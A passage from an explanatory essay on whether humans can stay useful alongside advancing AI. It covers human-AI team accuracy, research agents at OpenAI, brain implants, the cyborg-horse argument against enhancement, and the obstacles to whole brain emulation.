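Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but with so few experiments, this could easily be due to chance. The more common remedies, having the AI explain its answer or show its confidence level, made no significant difference.

### When a team can beat both of its members

Suppose a person and an AI system each answer the same questions, then choose one of their two answers to each. Together they can do better than either would alone only if each is sometimes right when the other is wrong, and if someone can tell which of them is right.

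Let *h* be the share of cases in which only the person is right, *a* the share in which only the AI is right, and *q* the share of these disputed cases in which the team picks the right answer. The team gets *q*(*a* + *h*) of all cases right through good choices, plus the cases in which both partners were right anyway. Always trusting the AI would get it *a*, plus the same cases. The team therefore beats the AI if:

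*q* > *a*/(*a* + *h*)

To beat the person too, *q* must also be greater than *h*/(*a* + *h*).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which the same design, with equally accurate AI, gave opposite results on two tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. When it was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

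If the partners' mistakes were unrelated, then in 100 hotel reviews only the AI would be right in about 33 and only the person in about 15. Always following the AI would settle 69% of these disagreements correctly, but the team's overall score, also 69%, implies that people settled only about 60% of them correctly. For birds, only the person would be right in about 22 cases out of 100 and only the AI in about 14. People could settle 61% of these disagreements correctly by always trusting themselves, but the team's overall score implies that they settled about 86% correctly. These figures are rough because the real mistakes may have been related. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people lose the ability to compete with AI and the ability to supervise it at about the same time.

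The standard rises steeply as the AI improves. Here the person is always right 80% of the time, and the two partners' mistakes are again unrelated:

| AI's accuracy alone | Accuracy of a team that settles every dispute correctly | Disputes the team must settle correctly to beat both partners |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | over 63% |
| 80% | 96% | over 50% |
| 90% | 98% | over 69% |
| 99% | 99.8% | over 96% |

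With an AI that is 99% accurate, the person would be right and the AI wrong in only 8 cases out of 1,000, while the AI would be right and the person wrong in 198. The person helps only if they correct more errors in the 8 cases than they introduce in the 198. The potential gain is still large, since someone who always knew which answer to trust would cut the AI's errors by four-fifths, but achieving it would take extraordinary judgment. In practice, there would probably be fewer than 8 errors the person could correct, because questions that are hard for a very good AI tend to be hard for people too.

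People don't need such judgment when answers are easy to check. Edwards could test a strange idea with an engine, so his bad ideas took up some time but didn't lose him games. A mathematician can likewise test an approach to a proof with a program that checks each step. Even someone who is rarely right can then help, as long as they sometimes think of something the AI wouldn't have tried. But easy checking also helps machines, both in training and when they generate and test thousands of ideas. Where answers are hard to check, AI tends to be weaker and people have more to add, but it is also harder to know when to listen to them.

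People also have to be better partners for an AI system than the alternatives. Copies of the system share its mistakes, so a person who makes different ones is more useful as a second opinion than another copy. But an AI system from a different company might also make different mistakes, and it would probably be faster and cheaper than a person. An employer therefore needs to know whether adding a person improves the best available team of machines, which comparisons with a single AI system can't show.

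### Research agents in 2026

According to OpenAI's September 2026 report on its own research, AI agents at the company were doing 3.1 workdays of work by mid-August for each day a human researcher worked. People still stepped in on over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and it counted only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish. The intervention figure also doesn't show how many tasks would have failed without help. A researcher might have stepped in to prevent a serious mistake, or just because they had changed their mind about what they wanted. To find out how much the help mattered, OpenAI would have to randomly assign similar tasks to agents working alone and to agents with a researcher, then compare the results and the time taken. It would also be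 useful to know how often the researchers' interventions made things worse.

Still, it seems unlikely that so many interventions were pointless, since researchers at OpenAI have plenty of other work and can leave an agent alone if it is doing well. The simplest explanation is that people were still improving the results of longer tasks in 2026, which would put AI research where chess was in 2005. Like the amateurs who won that tournament, the researchers were directing several machines at once and deciding what the machines should work on.

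High-level planning was only a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents produced. The agents may be bad at planning, or researchers may prefer to do it themselves. METR could not get useful test designs from AI models, which suggests that people were still better at at least some work of this kind. If the pattern in the older experiments holds, human help should be most valuable there. The results of planning are also the hardest to check, so researchers might keep doing it for some time after the agents have become better at it.

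## Can implants and other enhancements keep pace with AI?

People with enhanced brains might still add something to an AI system's work after people with ordinary brains no longer can. Implants are the most advanced attempt at such an enhancement, but companies and universities mostly develop them to help people with paralysis communicate and control devices. By October 2026, only about a hundred people worldwide had received a brain-computer interface in a clinical trial, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026).

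### How an implant reads the brain

People who can't move their hands can usually still try to. Neurons in the motor cortex then fire in a pattern that depends on the movement, although the message never reaches the muscles. An interface picks up the message in four steps:

1. Electrodes in or near the motor cortex detect small changes in voltage as neurons fire.
2. Electronics amplify these signals, turn them into numbers and send them to a computer.
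3. A decoder, which is a program that has learned from examples, estimates what movement the person is attempting.
4. The computer moves a cursor, types a letter or speaks a word, and the person sees or hears the result and adjusts.

Companies differ most in how they place the electrodes. Neuralink's surgical robot inserts 64 thin threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the brain, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says* (2026). Its competitor Synchron avoids brain surgery. Doctors insert its Stentrode, a mesh tube like the stents that hold arteries open, through the jugular vein and guide it to a blood vessel over the motor cortex. This spares brain tissue but leaves the electrodes further from the neurons.

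To train the decoder, researchers ask the person to attempt known movements many times. In one typing study, described in Smithsonian Magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts*, participants attempted 30 different finger movements, each standing for a key on a standard keyboard. Speech decoders look for phonemes, the sounds that make up words. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes how an implant can detect someone's attempt to make a "p" sound even if their mouth can't produce it. Software then assembles the sounds into words and sentences. Because it has learned which words tend to follow which, it can correct many misread sounds, though it might also replace an unusual word with a more common one.

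Sending signals into the brain is harder than reading them. An electrode can make neurons fire by passing a small current into the tissue, but it affects whichever neurons are nearby, and these may do different jobs. The engineer also has to know in advance which pattern of firing will have the desired effect. If a decoder misreads someone who is typing, they can delete the wrong letter, but a badly chosen current changes what they feel or perceive. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) treats stimulation as a source of risk in addition to the implant itself.

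Neuralink is working on an implant of this kind, Blindsight, which would give blind people some vision by stimulating the visual cortex. Neurotech Reports describes a chip for it with 1,680 channels. If every channel produced a separate dot of light, the user would see about 41 by 41 dots, enough for roughly thirty crude letters. That could change a blind person's life, but a sighted person already gets far more visual information by looking at a phone.

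### What people have done with implants

Researchers often test cursor control by asking someone to click on one target after another in a grid. Someone who clicked the correct square in a grid of about a thousand once a second would score 10 bits per second. In a 2017 Stanford study, the best of three participants reached 3.7, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. According to Neuralink's own publications, cited in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), people without paralysis average 8 to 10 with a mouse, several of the company's participants have reached this range, and one of them passed 10 in his first week.

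Typing with an implant falls further short of what healthy people can do. The faster of the two participants in the keyboard study, who had a spinal cord injury, typed 22 words a minute and got 1.6% of them wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. The other had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and typed more slowly. Neuralink says some of its participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining moving their ten fingers.

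Speech decoders can be faster. In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reported that a woman who had lost her speech to a stroke could produce 78 words a minute, but about a quarter of the words were wrong and the vocabulary was only about 1,000 words. The following year a team at the University of California, Davis, decoded 97.5% of words correctly from a vocabulary of 125,000. Its participant, Casey Harrell, who has ALS, spoke at about 32 words a minute. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) reports that the Davis team then tested an interface in Harrell's home, a more realistic setting than a laboratory, and published the results in June 2026.

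In September Paradromics (2026) announced that its first participant had chosen her own words, answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren on the phone. She had previously copied sentences that researchers gave her. She is 68 and has a disease that makes her speech very hard to understand. Her implant has more than 400 electrodes.

Implants can also pick up inner speech, or words that someone only imagines saying. In 2025, Stanford researchers working with four people with severe paralysis reported decoding imagined sentences from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with up to 74% of the words correct. Imagining speech is less tiring than attempting to speak, but getting a quarter of the words wrong would badly disrupt most conversations.

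| Task | People with implants | People without paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cursor | Just over 10 bits per second, according to Neuralink | 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse |
| Typing | 22 words a minute in a university study; up to 40 according to Neuralink | About 120 words a minute for an expert |
| Talking | 32 words a minute with 2.5% wrong; 78 with about 25% wrong | About 160 words a minute |
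| Taking in text | Implants don't do this | About 250 words a minute by reading |

The best implants let people with paralysis move a cursor about as well as anyone else, but type or talk more slowly than healthy people. These are great medical achievements, but a healthy person would gain nothing from them. In 2024 Musk predicted that Neuralink would exceed the record "by orders of magnitude in the years to come". The best cursor score the company has reported since is a little under three times Stanford's 2017 record, and close to the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister consider the limit of human behaviour.

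Paradromics advertises a much higher benchmark rate of over 200 bits per second, with a delay of 56 milliseconds. But the company obtained it by playing sequences of tones to sheep and measuring how well the implant's signals identified the tones. The test is useful for comparing how much information different devices' electrodes can carry out of a brain, but it doesn't show that a person could produce 200 bits of intended words or decisions per second.

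Surgery also has to be worth the risk. In 2024, weeks after Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant, several threads came out of his brain and he lost control of the cursor. The company restored it by changing the software that reads the signals. Neuralink says that it has since fixed the problem, with better signals in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that its device has caused no serious harm. Tu is more cautious about the field in general, concluding that no type of implant should count as generally safe yet because studies are small, some include the same people, and long-term monitoring is incomplete. Someone who can't speak may reasonably accept that uncertainty, but a person who can already use a mouse and keyboard has much less reason to.

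### What the companies plan

On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that the FDA requires before a company can sell a device. Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink has permission to test the implant, not to sell it. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) says the trial will be open to a limited number of people with ALS. Neuralink hasn't said how many will take part or how long the trial will last. Its smaller speech trial began in October 2025 and should finish in October 2028, according to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256*.

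Neuralink wants to reach 140 words a minute, Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports. It also plans to start implanting healthy people by 2030, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*. At the end of 2025, Musk said that high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery would begin in 2026. The number of trial participants rose from 21 in January to just over 30 in November. Production may have grown faster, but very few people have implants still.

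Ten people received Synchron's first brain implant and used it to send messages, shop online and control an iPad, but in 2026 the company paused trials of its second device because of a fault in the cable that carries signals away from the implant. According to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), the company says it chose to pause the trials itself and found no safety problem. Synchron is also cutting jobs while it assembles a team in San Diego to develop an improved cable and implant, as well as a separate device that would go "beyond the blood vessels".

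Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, announced $252 million in funding in January 2026 and wants to avoid placing anything in brain tissue. Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026) quotes its plan to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes" and to send and receive information by ultrasound. The company says it thinks about this work in decades, not years, and by October it had not named any product. Some of its founders previously worked at a nonprofit that used ultrasound to detect brain signals related to hearing in people with head injuries. That result is real, but it is still far from an interface that lets someone think together with an AI system.

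Ultrasound measures blood flow, which increases where neurons are active, so it can cover much more of the brain than electrodes. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, while ultrasound could in theory record a million separate points. Aleph is developing the technology, and in June it published a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the skull. But ultrasound is less precise than electrodes, and slower. If a million points covered a whole brain of 86 billion neurons, each point would average over about 86,000 of them. Blood flow also takes about a second to respond, and a typist can press ten keys in that time.

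### Reading a movement is not adding knowledge

All the implants that people now use to type or talk read decisions the person has already made. When Harrell tries to say a sentence, he has already worked out what he thinks and chosen his words, and the decoder only produces the speech that his mouth can't. A better decoder would let him talk faster, but he wouldn't know more or reason better.

Nobody knows how to add knowledge directly to the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI researchers who want a halt to AI development, say scientists are still far from decoding the "data format" of thought, belief and experience. They make this point in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A computer can open a photograph because engineers wrote down rules for storing photographs as numbers, but nobody designed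 the brain's format, and it may differ from one brain to the next.

The method that works for movement doesn't carry over easily to knowledge. A researcher can ask someone to bend their left thumb a hundred times and record the brain activity, which gives the decoder a hundred labeled examples. It is much less clear what to record to find out how a lawyer's brain stores contract law. That knowledge probably depends on the strengths of a huge number of connections in many parts of the brain, and the same connections help to store other things. Even with a perfect record from one lawyer, a surgeon wouldn't know what to change in the brain of someone who had never studied law, because the new knowledge would have to fit what that person already believes and can do.

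Scientists can decode some things other than movement. Aleph points to research that uses brain scans to reconstruct the pictures people are looking at. But the researchers know which picture each person saw, so they again have examples labeled with the right answer. Recovering an image that has just entered through the eyes is also much easier than finding a belief, let alone writing a new one.

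Brain stimulation might improve thinking without adding knowledge. ReEmerge (2026), a medical device company, plans to stimulate the central thalamus, a part of the brain involved in attention, in up to 40 people with brain injuries. It hopes to revive circuits that still work but have become underactive. A similar device that sharpened healthy people's attention would be an enhancement, but the benefit would probably resemble that of sleeping well. Users would still have to study to learn a subject such as contract law.

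### The cyborg horse argument

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that enhanced humans have no realistic chance of keeping up with unrestrained AI progress. They compare such humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year Ford introduced the Model T. A cyborg horse that could match the fastest racing car is possible in principle. But nobody would build one before racing cars existed, or at about the same time, even if they started two to twenty years before the first mass-market car.

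AI developers can redesign a system from scratch and discard failed versions within days. Improving a human brain is harder because surgeons have to work around existing anatomy that evolved for other purposes, and keep the patient alive throughout.

Yudkowsky and Soares's second argument is that existing technology is already very good. A screen already lets people download information from the internet into their brains, because the visual cortex takes in written words well. To improve on reading, an implant would have to put the information into a form that the person can use immediately. Keyboards, mice and steering wheels are similarly hard to beat for output. They add that even if a person could download experiences and control ten computers at once, an AI might do the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers.

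The comparison with screens is persuasive for today's implants. A person reading 250 words a minute takes in several times more text than the best typing implant produces, without surgery. The comparison is weaker for future implants. Reading is slow because the reader has to turn words into understanding, and an interface that used the brain's own format might skip part of that work. Whether implants can keep pace with AI therefore depends on how soon someone discovers that format, and on what else happens when they do.

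Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a partial discovery about the brain would help AI before it helped people. Suppose neuroscientists partly work out how people store skills so that they can learn a new one from a few examples. An AI researcher could try the idea in software that week, and it wouldn't matter if most attempts failed. A company applying the same idea to people would need to finish the science, build a device and spend years on trials. Yudkowsky and Soares seem right that AI would benefit first, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Recent AI progress owes much to computing power and training data, so a discovery about the brain might add little.

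Steady improvement in people would also not be enough if AI kept improving faster. The blogger niplav argues in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* that interfaces offer a constant-factor advantage. If an implant made people twice as fast or intelligent, the advantage would disappear once the AI had improved by the same factor. The length of task that AI systems can complete has been doubling about every four months. If a tenfold improvement in people were equivalent to a tenfold increase in task length, it would make up for just over 13 months of progress. Task length is not a measure of intelligence, so the conversion is very rough, but even a hundredfold improvement would make up for only a little over two years at that rate.

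The horse analogy leaves out that horses lost their work because people preferred cars. People never had to run as fast as a car to benefit from one, because they could steer it. They may not need to keep up with AI either, if they can steer it. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent AI that lets people steer it. If they are right, the main danger is that people can't control AI, rather than that they are too slow.

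Yudkowsky and Soares still want humanity to enhance people. They think smarter humans might find a way out of the danger, even though they would never match superintelligence. The enhanced people would need to be better than today's scientists at certain problems, a much lower standard than being better than the machines. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that enhancement can't replace a halt to AI research, and the halt would also give the enhanced people time to work.

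### Faster neuroscience or slower AI

The best reply to the cyborg horse argument is that AI could also speed up human enhancement. OpenAI says in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that AI will accelerate neuroscience, bioengineering and device design. It also expects AI to improve interfaces directly by inferring what people intend from limited, noisy signals. OpenAI is an investor in Merge, but the second claim already has some support, since Neuralink restored Arbaugh's cursor control by changing software, without another operation.

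The first claim is plausible too, but some of the work can't go much faster. Suppose a useful enhancement would take 20 years: 12 for research and design and eight for trials. If AI made the research and design ten times faster, the project would still take 9.2 years. An implant trial has to follow patients for several years after surgery to find out whether the device still works and they are still well. Better simulations might reduce the number of trials, but regulators and patients would need good reasons to trust them.

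AI would also speed up AI research, where developers can run many experiments in a day. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that this has begun. For enhancement to catch up, AI would have to help neuroscience more than it helps AI research. There is no sign of that so far, and clinical trials take years, which is a reason to expect the opposite.

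Another idea is to avoid the single brain's limits by connecting several brains. A reader of niplav's post suggests that people could become superintelligent together, with narrow AI programs translating between their brains. This would require the data format that nobody has found, and probably a different translation for each pair of people. Identical copies of an AI system could share what they learn without any translation.

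Slower AI development is the stronger half of the reply. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about *unrestrained* progress, so they could accept that enhancement would matter if governments held AI at roughly its present level for 30 years. But the limit would have to last about as long as enhancement takes. The pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 lasted weeks or had no fixed length. Korinek and Suh's model suggests that a limit lasting decades would become more and more expensive to keep.

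A smaller improvement would still help people who work with machines. In the earlier example of a hybrid that finishes a 100-hour project with five hours of human work, doubling the person's speed would cut the total time almost in half. The wholly electronic rival would then be about 26 times as fast as the hybrid, down from 51. For work that is mostly waiting for experiments, the same enhancement could make the two nearly equal.

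### Genes and extra brain tissue

Parents might one day be able to choose or edit embryos for higher intelligence. Many genes each affect intelligence slightly, so large gains would require reliably editing many of them or predicting their combined effect very accurately. Even then, the result would be a better biological brain, with neurons no faster than anyone else's.

The delay before genetic enhancement of embryos could help is easier to estimate than the size of the benefit. A child conceived at the beginning of 2027 would turn 18 in late 2045 and might finish a doctorate around 2055. If the contest with AI ends before 2040, enhancing embryos would come too late to help, however well it works. It could matter a great deal if AI develops slowly or if governments limit it for a generation. Editing adults' genes would avoid this wait, but doctors would have to reach billions of neurons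 safely, and many of the relevant genes probably have most of their effect while the brain is still developing.

Brain organoids are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kitamura (2025) considers adding them to a person's brain to help it keep up with AI, and uses a mathematical model to compare organoids, brain-machine interfaces and a combination of the two.

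The model assumes that a person truly consents to a decision only if their own brain does the processing that determines whether the consent is valid. However powerful an electronic device is, the information that passes between it and the brain can't exceed the brain's capacity, Φ<sub>H</sub>, so an interface alone reaches a limit. Organoids count as part of the brain, so they raise the limit to Φ<sub>H</sub> + Δφ, where Δφ is the capacity of the added tissue. Kitamura assumes that larger organoids are more likely to change who the person is, so he favours combining organoids with an interface, which needs less tissue than organoids alone.

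The argument about consent explains well why a person with a powerful implant might not really be in charge of it. But the claim that organoids could keep pace depends on the assumption that Δφ can grow without limit. Kitamura also assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially. Suppose it doubles every year from the point where it equals one human brain, and that capacity is proportional to the amount of tissue. After ten years, keeping up through tissue alone would take 1,024 times as much as a normal brain contains, or about 1.4 tonnes. No skull could hold that much, and nerve signals would take far too long to cross it.

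A small organoid might still help, perhaps first as a repair for damaged brain tissue. Human neurons take months or years to mature, and the new tissue would need a blood supply and useful connections to the old. The person would then have to learn to use it. Researchers would also have to watch for seizures, tumours and personality changes before offering it to healthy people. This could easily take two decades, even if the first experiments went well.

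## How would a complete replacement of the brain work, and how near is it?

If enhanced brains can't keep up with AI, people could try to replace the brain altogether. This would help only if it became possible before the contest was over, which is what the timing premise claims. Nobody has yet fully emulated any animal's brain, not even that of a worm with 300 neurons. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on the problem.

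### Scanning a brain and running the copy

Chalmers reported a common view that the first workable method would destroy the original brain. In his version, technicians freeze the brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model. With current techniques, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Record. While the person is alive, researchers measure how their neurons fire.
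2. Preserve. After death, technicians treat the brain with chemicals that fix its structure in place.
3. Slice. A machine cuts the tissue into sections a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre).
4. Image. Electron microscopes photograph each section in enough detail to show synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.
5. Trace. Software follows each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, or complete wiring diagram.
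6. Model and run. Programmers write equations for how each neuron responds, adjust them to fit the data, and connect the model to a real or virtual body.

Tracing has taken the most human labour, but it is quickly getting cheaper. Mapping the first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100. Schons (2026) says in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a new AI tool from Google reduces human checking about 80-fold.

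Imaging is harder to speed up, because each microscope can cover only a limited amount of tissue a day. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that imaging one human brain with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 machine-years. A newer method, expansion microscopy, uses a gel to swell the tissue to around 20 times its normal width, so that ordinary light microscopes can show the synapses. The essay estimates that 16,000 fast light microscopes could image a human brain this way in a year, for about $4 billion. Nobody has yet made microscopes this fast work at the necessary level of detail. The figures are also rough, and the essay's author worked out many of them with help from the AI system Claude.

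### Replacing neurons one at a time

The other main route keeps the person awake and alive. In the version Chalmers describes, tiny robots enter the brain and each attaches itself to one neuron. The robot learns which other neurons that neuron connects to and how it responds to them. Once the robot can imitate the neuron well enough, it takes the neuron's place, perhaps sending signals by radio to an outside computer that does the processing. It then moves on to another neuron, and the robots continue until they have replaced every neuron.

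This has one big advantage over scanning: the robots would study each neuron while it was working. But a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, with an average of about 2,000 connections each. To finish within a year, the robots would have to replace about 2,700 neurons every second without disturbing the rest. They would also need to watch each neuron long enough to find out how it changes as the person learns, which might take weeks.

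Heat would be another problem. Electronics that used ten times the brain's 20 watts would produce 200 watts of heat inside the skull. Moving the processing to an outside computer would reduce the heat, but the radio link would have to carry an enormous amount of data. Schons calculates that reading every neuron 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion readings a second.

No such robots exist, and the available cost and date estimates are for scanning. Scanning a living brain without damaging it also looks remote. Chalmers wrote that no suitable technology was on the horizon, and the essay on the AI transition gives figures that support this. Showing synapses requires a resolution of about 15 nanometres. Hospital brain scanners resolve about 100,000 nanometres at best, and the sharpest optical methods for living tissue reach 1,000 nanometres but work only to a depth of about a millimetre.

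### What a wiring diagram leaves out

In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom distinguished between simulating a brain and emulating it. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

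Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. The simplest models treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. More realistic models divide each neuron into compartments, because its branches process signals on the way, and may also track the channels that let charged particles in and out. Dividing neurons this way can take about 100 times as much computing. At worst, a model might have to represent individual molecules and their shapes. Each extra level of detail requires measuring more about the original brain, and if the scan missed something important, nobody could repeat it.

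Electron microscope images show the shapes of neurons but very little of their chemistry. They don't show which receptors a synapse has, although these affect how strongly one neuron influences another. They often miss gap junctions, where electric current passes directly between cells. They also can't track neuropeptides, chemical messengers that spread between neurons and change how those neurons behave. Expansion microscopy can label some of the missing proteins, but only a limited number at a time.

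The least understood part is how a brain learns. Scientists have good equations for how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds. But synapses also strengthen and weaken over minutes or hours, and new ones grow over days or weeks. These slower changes depend on genes, proteins, hormones and sleep. Researchers can't watch them happen synapse by synapse across a whole brain, because the microscopes with enough resolution work only on dead tissue.

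Most existing models therefore keep the synapses fixed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that a person emulated this way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form new memories. If the model included learning but got the rules slightly wrong, the person might gradually change, much as people do when they take a mind-altering drug for years.

### Worms, flies and mice

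The worm *C. elegans* shows the limits of a wiring diagram. Its connectome took 15 years to produce, and researchers have since mapped about ten more worms. Yet when Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons, signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, partly because the neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses.

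BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is probably the best worm model so far. It represents 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in fine detail. It can't learn, but it controls a simulated 96-muscle body, which zigzags towards attractive chemicals much as a real worm does. Zhao and colleagues compared the model with electrical recordings from five kinds of neuron and with the activity of whole networks in living worms. The network comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had chosen the model's synapse strengths to reproduce network activity.

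Schons thinks that critics of emulation make too much of the lack of a good worm model. A crawling worm twists and swings its head so quickly that researchers have never recorded more than about half of its neurons at once. If that is the main obstacle, the lack of a model is better evidence that the data are hard to collect than that emulation is impossible. But this is not very reassuring for larger brains, where the data are even harder to get. The best recordings from mice cover about one neuron in 70.

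Fruit flies have provided the most impressive results. Shiu and colleagues (2024) used a complete map of a female fly's brain to model more than 127,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. They adjusted only one number, which set the strength of every synapse. They chose it so that activating the neurons that detect sugar would produce a strong response in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts.

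They then used the model to predict which neurons would respond to different tastes or to a touch on the antennae, and which ones the fly needed for feeding and grooming. To check the predictions, they recorded from neurons in living flies, silenced some genetically and switched others on with light. The model was right in 91% of 164 cases. This is a strong result for a model with one adjustable number, and it suggests that wiring explains a lot about simple, quick behaviours. But the model's neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, and it leaves out gap junctions, learning and most chemical signalling. (Shiu is also one of Zanichelli's co-authors, so their report's account of his model isn't independent.)

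The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, or about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Scientists also recorded the tissue's activity while the mouse was alive, so they can study how a neuron's structure relates to what it does. A similar sample of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked 104 of them.

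In 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran a computer model with as many neurons as a human brain. It had 86 billion simplified neurons and ran on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120th of normal speed. But the researchers had to guess most of the wiring from a scan a million times too coarse to show single cells. We can learn something from the model about the hardware an emulation would need, but almost nothing about how to copy a person.

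### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, rubbed its front feet together and drank from a bowl. The brain-emulation organisation Carboncopies says Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* explains that Eon, where Shiu is a senior scientist, had connected his model to an existing simulation of a fly's body.

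*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that critics asked how Eon's brain model could control the body at all, since it seemed to lack the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. If other software worked out how to move the legs, realistic walking is no evidence that Eon copied the brain correctly. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon and president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who said he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

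*The digital sphinx*, a paper in the journal *eLife* on whether a worm's brain can control a fly's body, shows why a lifelike video isn't good evidence. According to a review published with it, the researchers built a deliberately absurd combination of brain and body and trained it, by rewarding it for moving correctly, to imitate real animal behaviour convincingly. So with enough training, a model can behave like a fly even if it works nothing like one.

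The same problem came up again in September 2026, after researchers released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that the map has more than 166,000 neurons and that programmers soon had it playing the video game Doom. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) found that most of these demonstrations with public code didn't cover the whole path from the senses to movement. The creator of one, in which a virtual fly plays a rhythm game, said the fly had learned a single track and couldn't play others.

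A better test is whether a model can predict something its builders didn't use to make it, such as what a fly will do after someone silences a particular neuron. By that standard, Shiu's 164 predictions from 2024 are better evidence than Eon's video. Carboncopies wants the field to agree on tests before anyone claims success. Agreeing in advance would be even more important for a human emulation, because someone might give up their brain based on the result.

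### From 140,000 neurons to 86 billion

A human brain has about 614,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. At $100 per neuron, mapping it would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons points out that the price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron for a human connectome to cost around $1 billion.

Neuron count makes the task look easier than it is, as the figures for tissue and data show:

| | Neurons | Tissue to image | Images at 10-nanometre resolution | Wiring mapped so far |
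|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | 0.002 to 0.006 mm³ (whole body) | 4 to 12 terabytes | All |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | 80 terabytes | All |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500 mm³ | 1 million terabytes | About 0.2% |
| Human | 86 billion | 1.2 million mm³ | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes | Less than 0.0001% |

The amount of imaging depends on volume, and a human brain has about 30 million times the volume of a fly's. That is nearly 50 times the ratio of their neuron counts. Human neurons also have more connections. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains slightly fewer neurons than a fly's whole brain but about ten times as many synapses, and a human brain has over three million times as many synapses as the fly's. Mouse neurons are also harder to trace because their branches are longer and more complicated. Checking one can take 40 hours or more, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for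 a fly neuron.

Better machines and more money might solve these problems, but it is less clear what to do about the missing recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, so scientists would have to work out how human neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. They hope to learn how to do this in small animals, where they can measure everything and check their answers. Schons calls the approach speculative. Even if it works in flies, it will be hard to confirm in people, because researchers can't silence healthy people's neurons one by one to see what happens.

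A human emulation also has to stay accurate for much longer than a fly emulation. A fly lives for a few weeks or months, and Shiu's model covers only brief reactions. Someone who replaced their brain would want to remember their friends and keep roughly the same character for decades, so small errors in the learning rules would have far more time to build up.

### When might it be possible?

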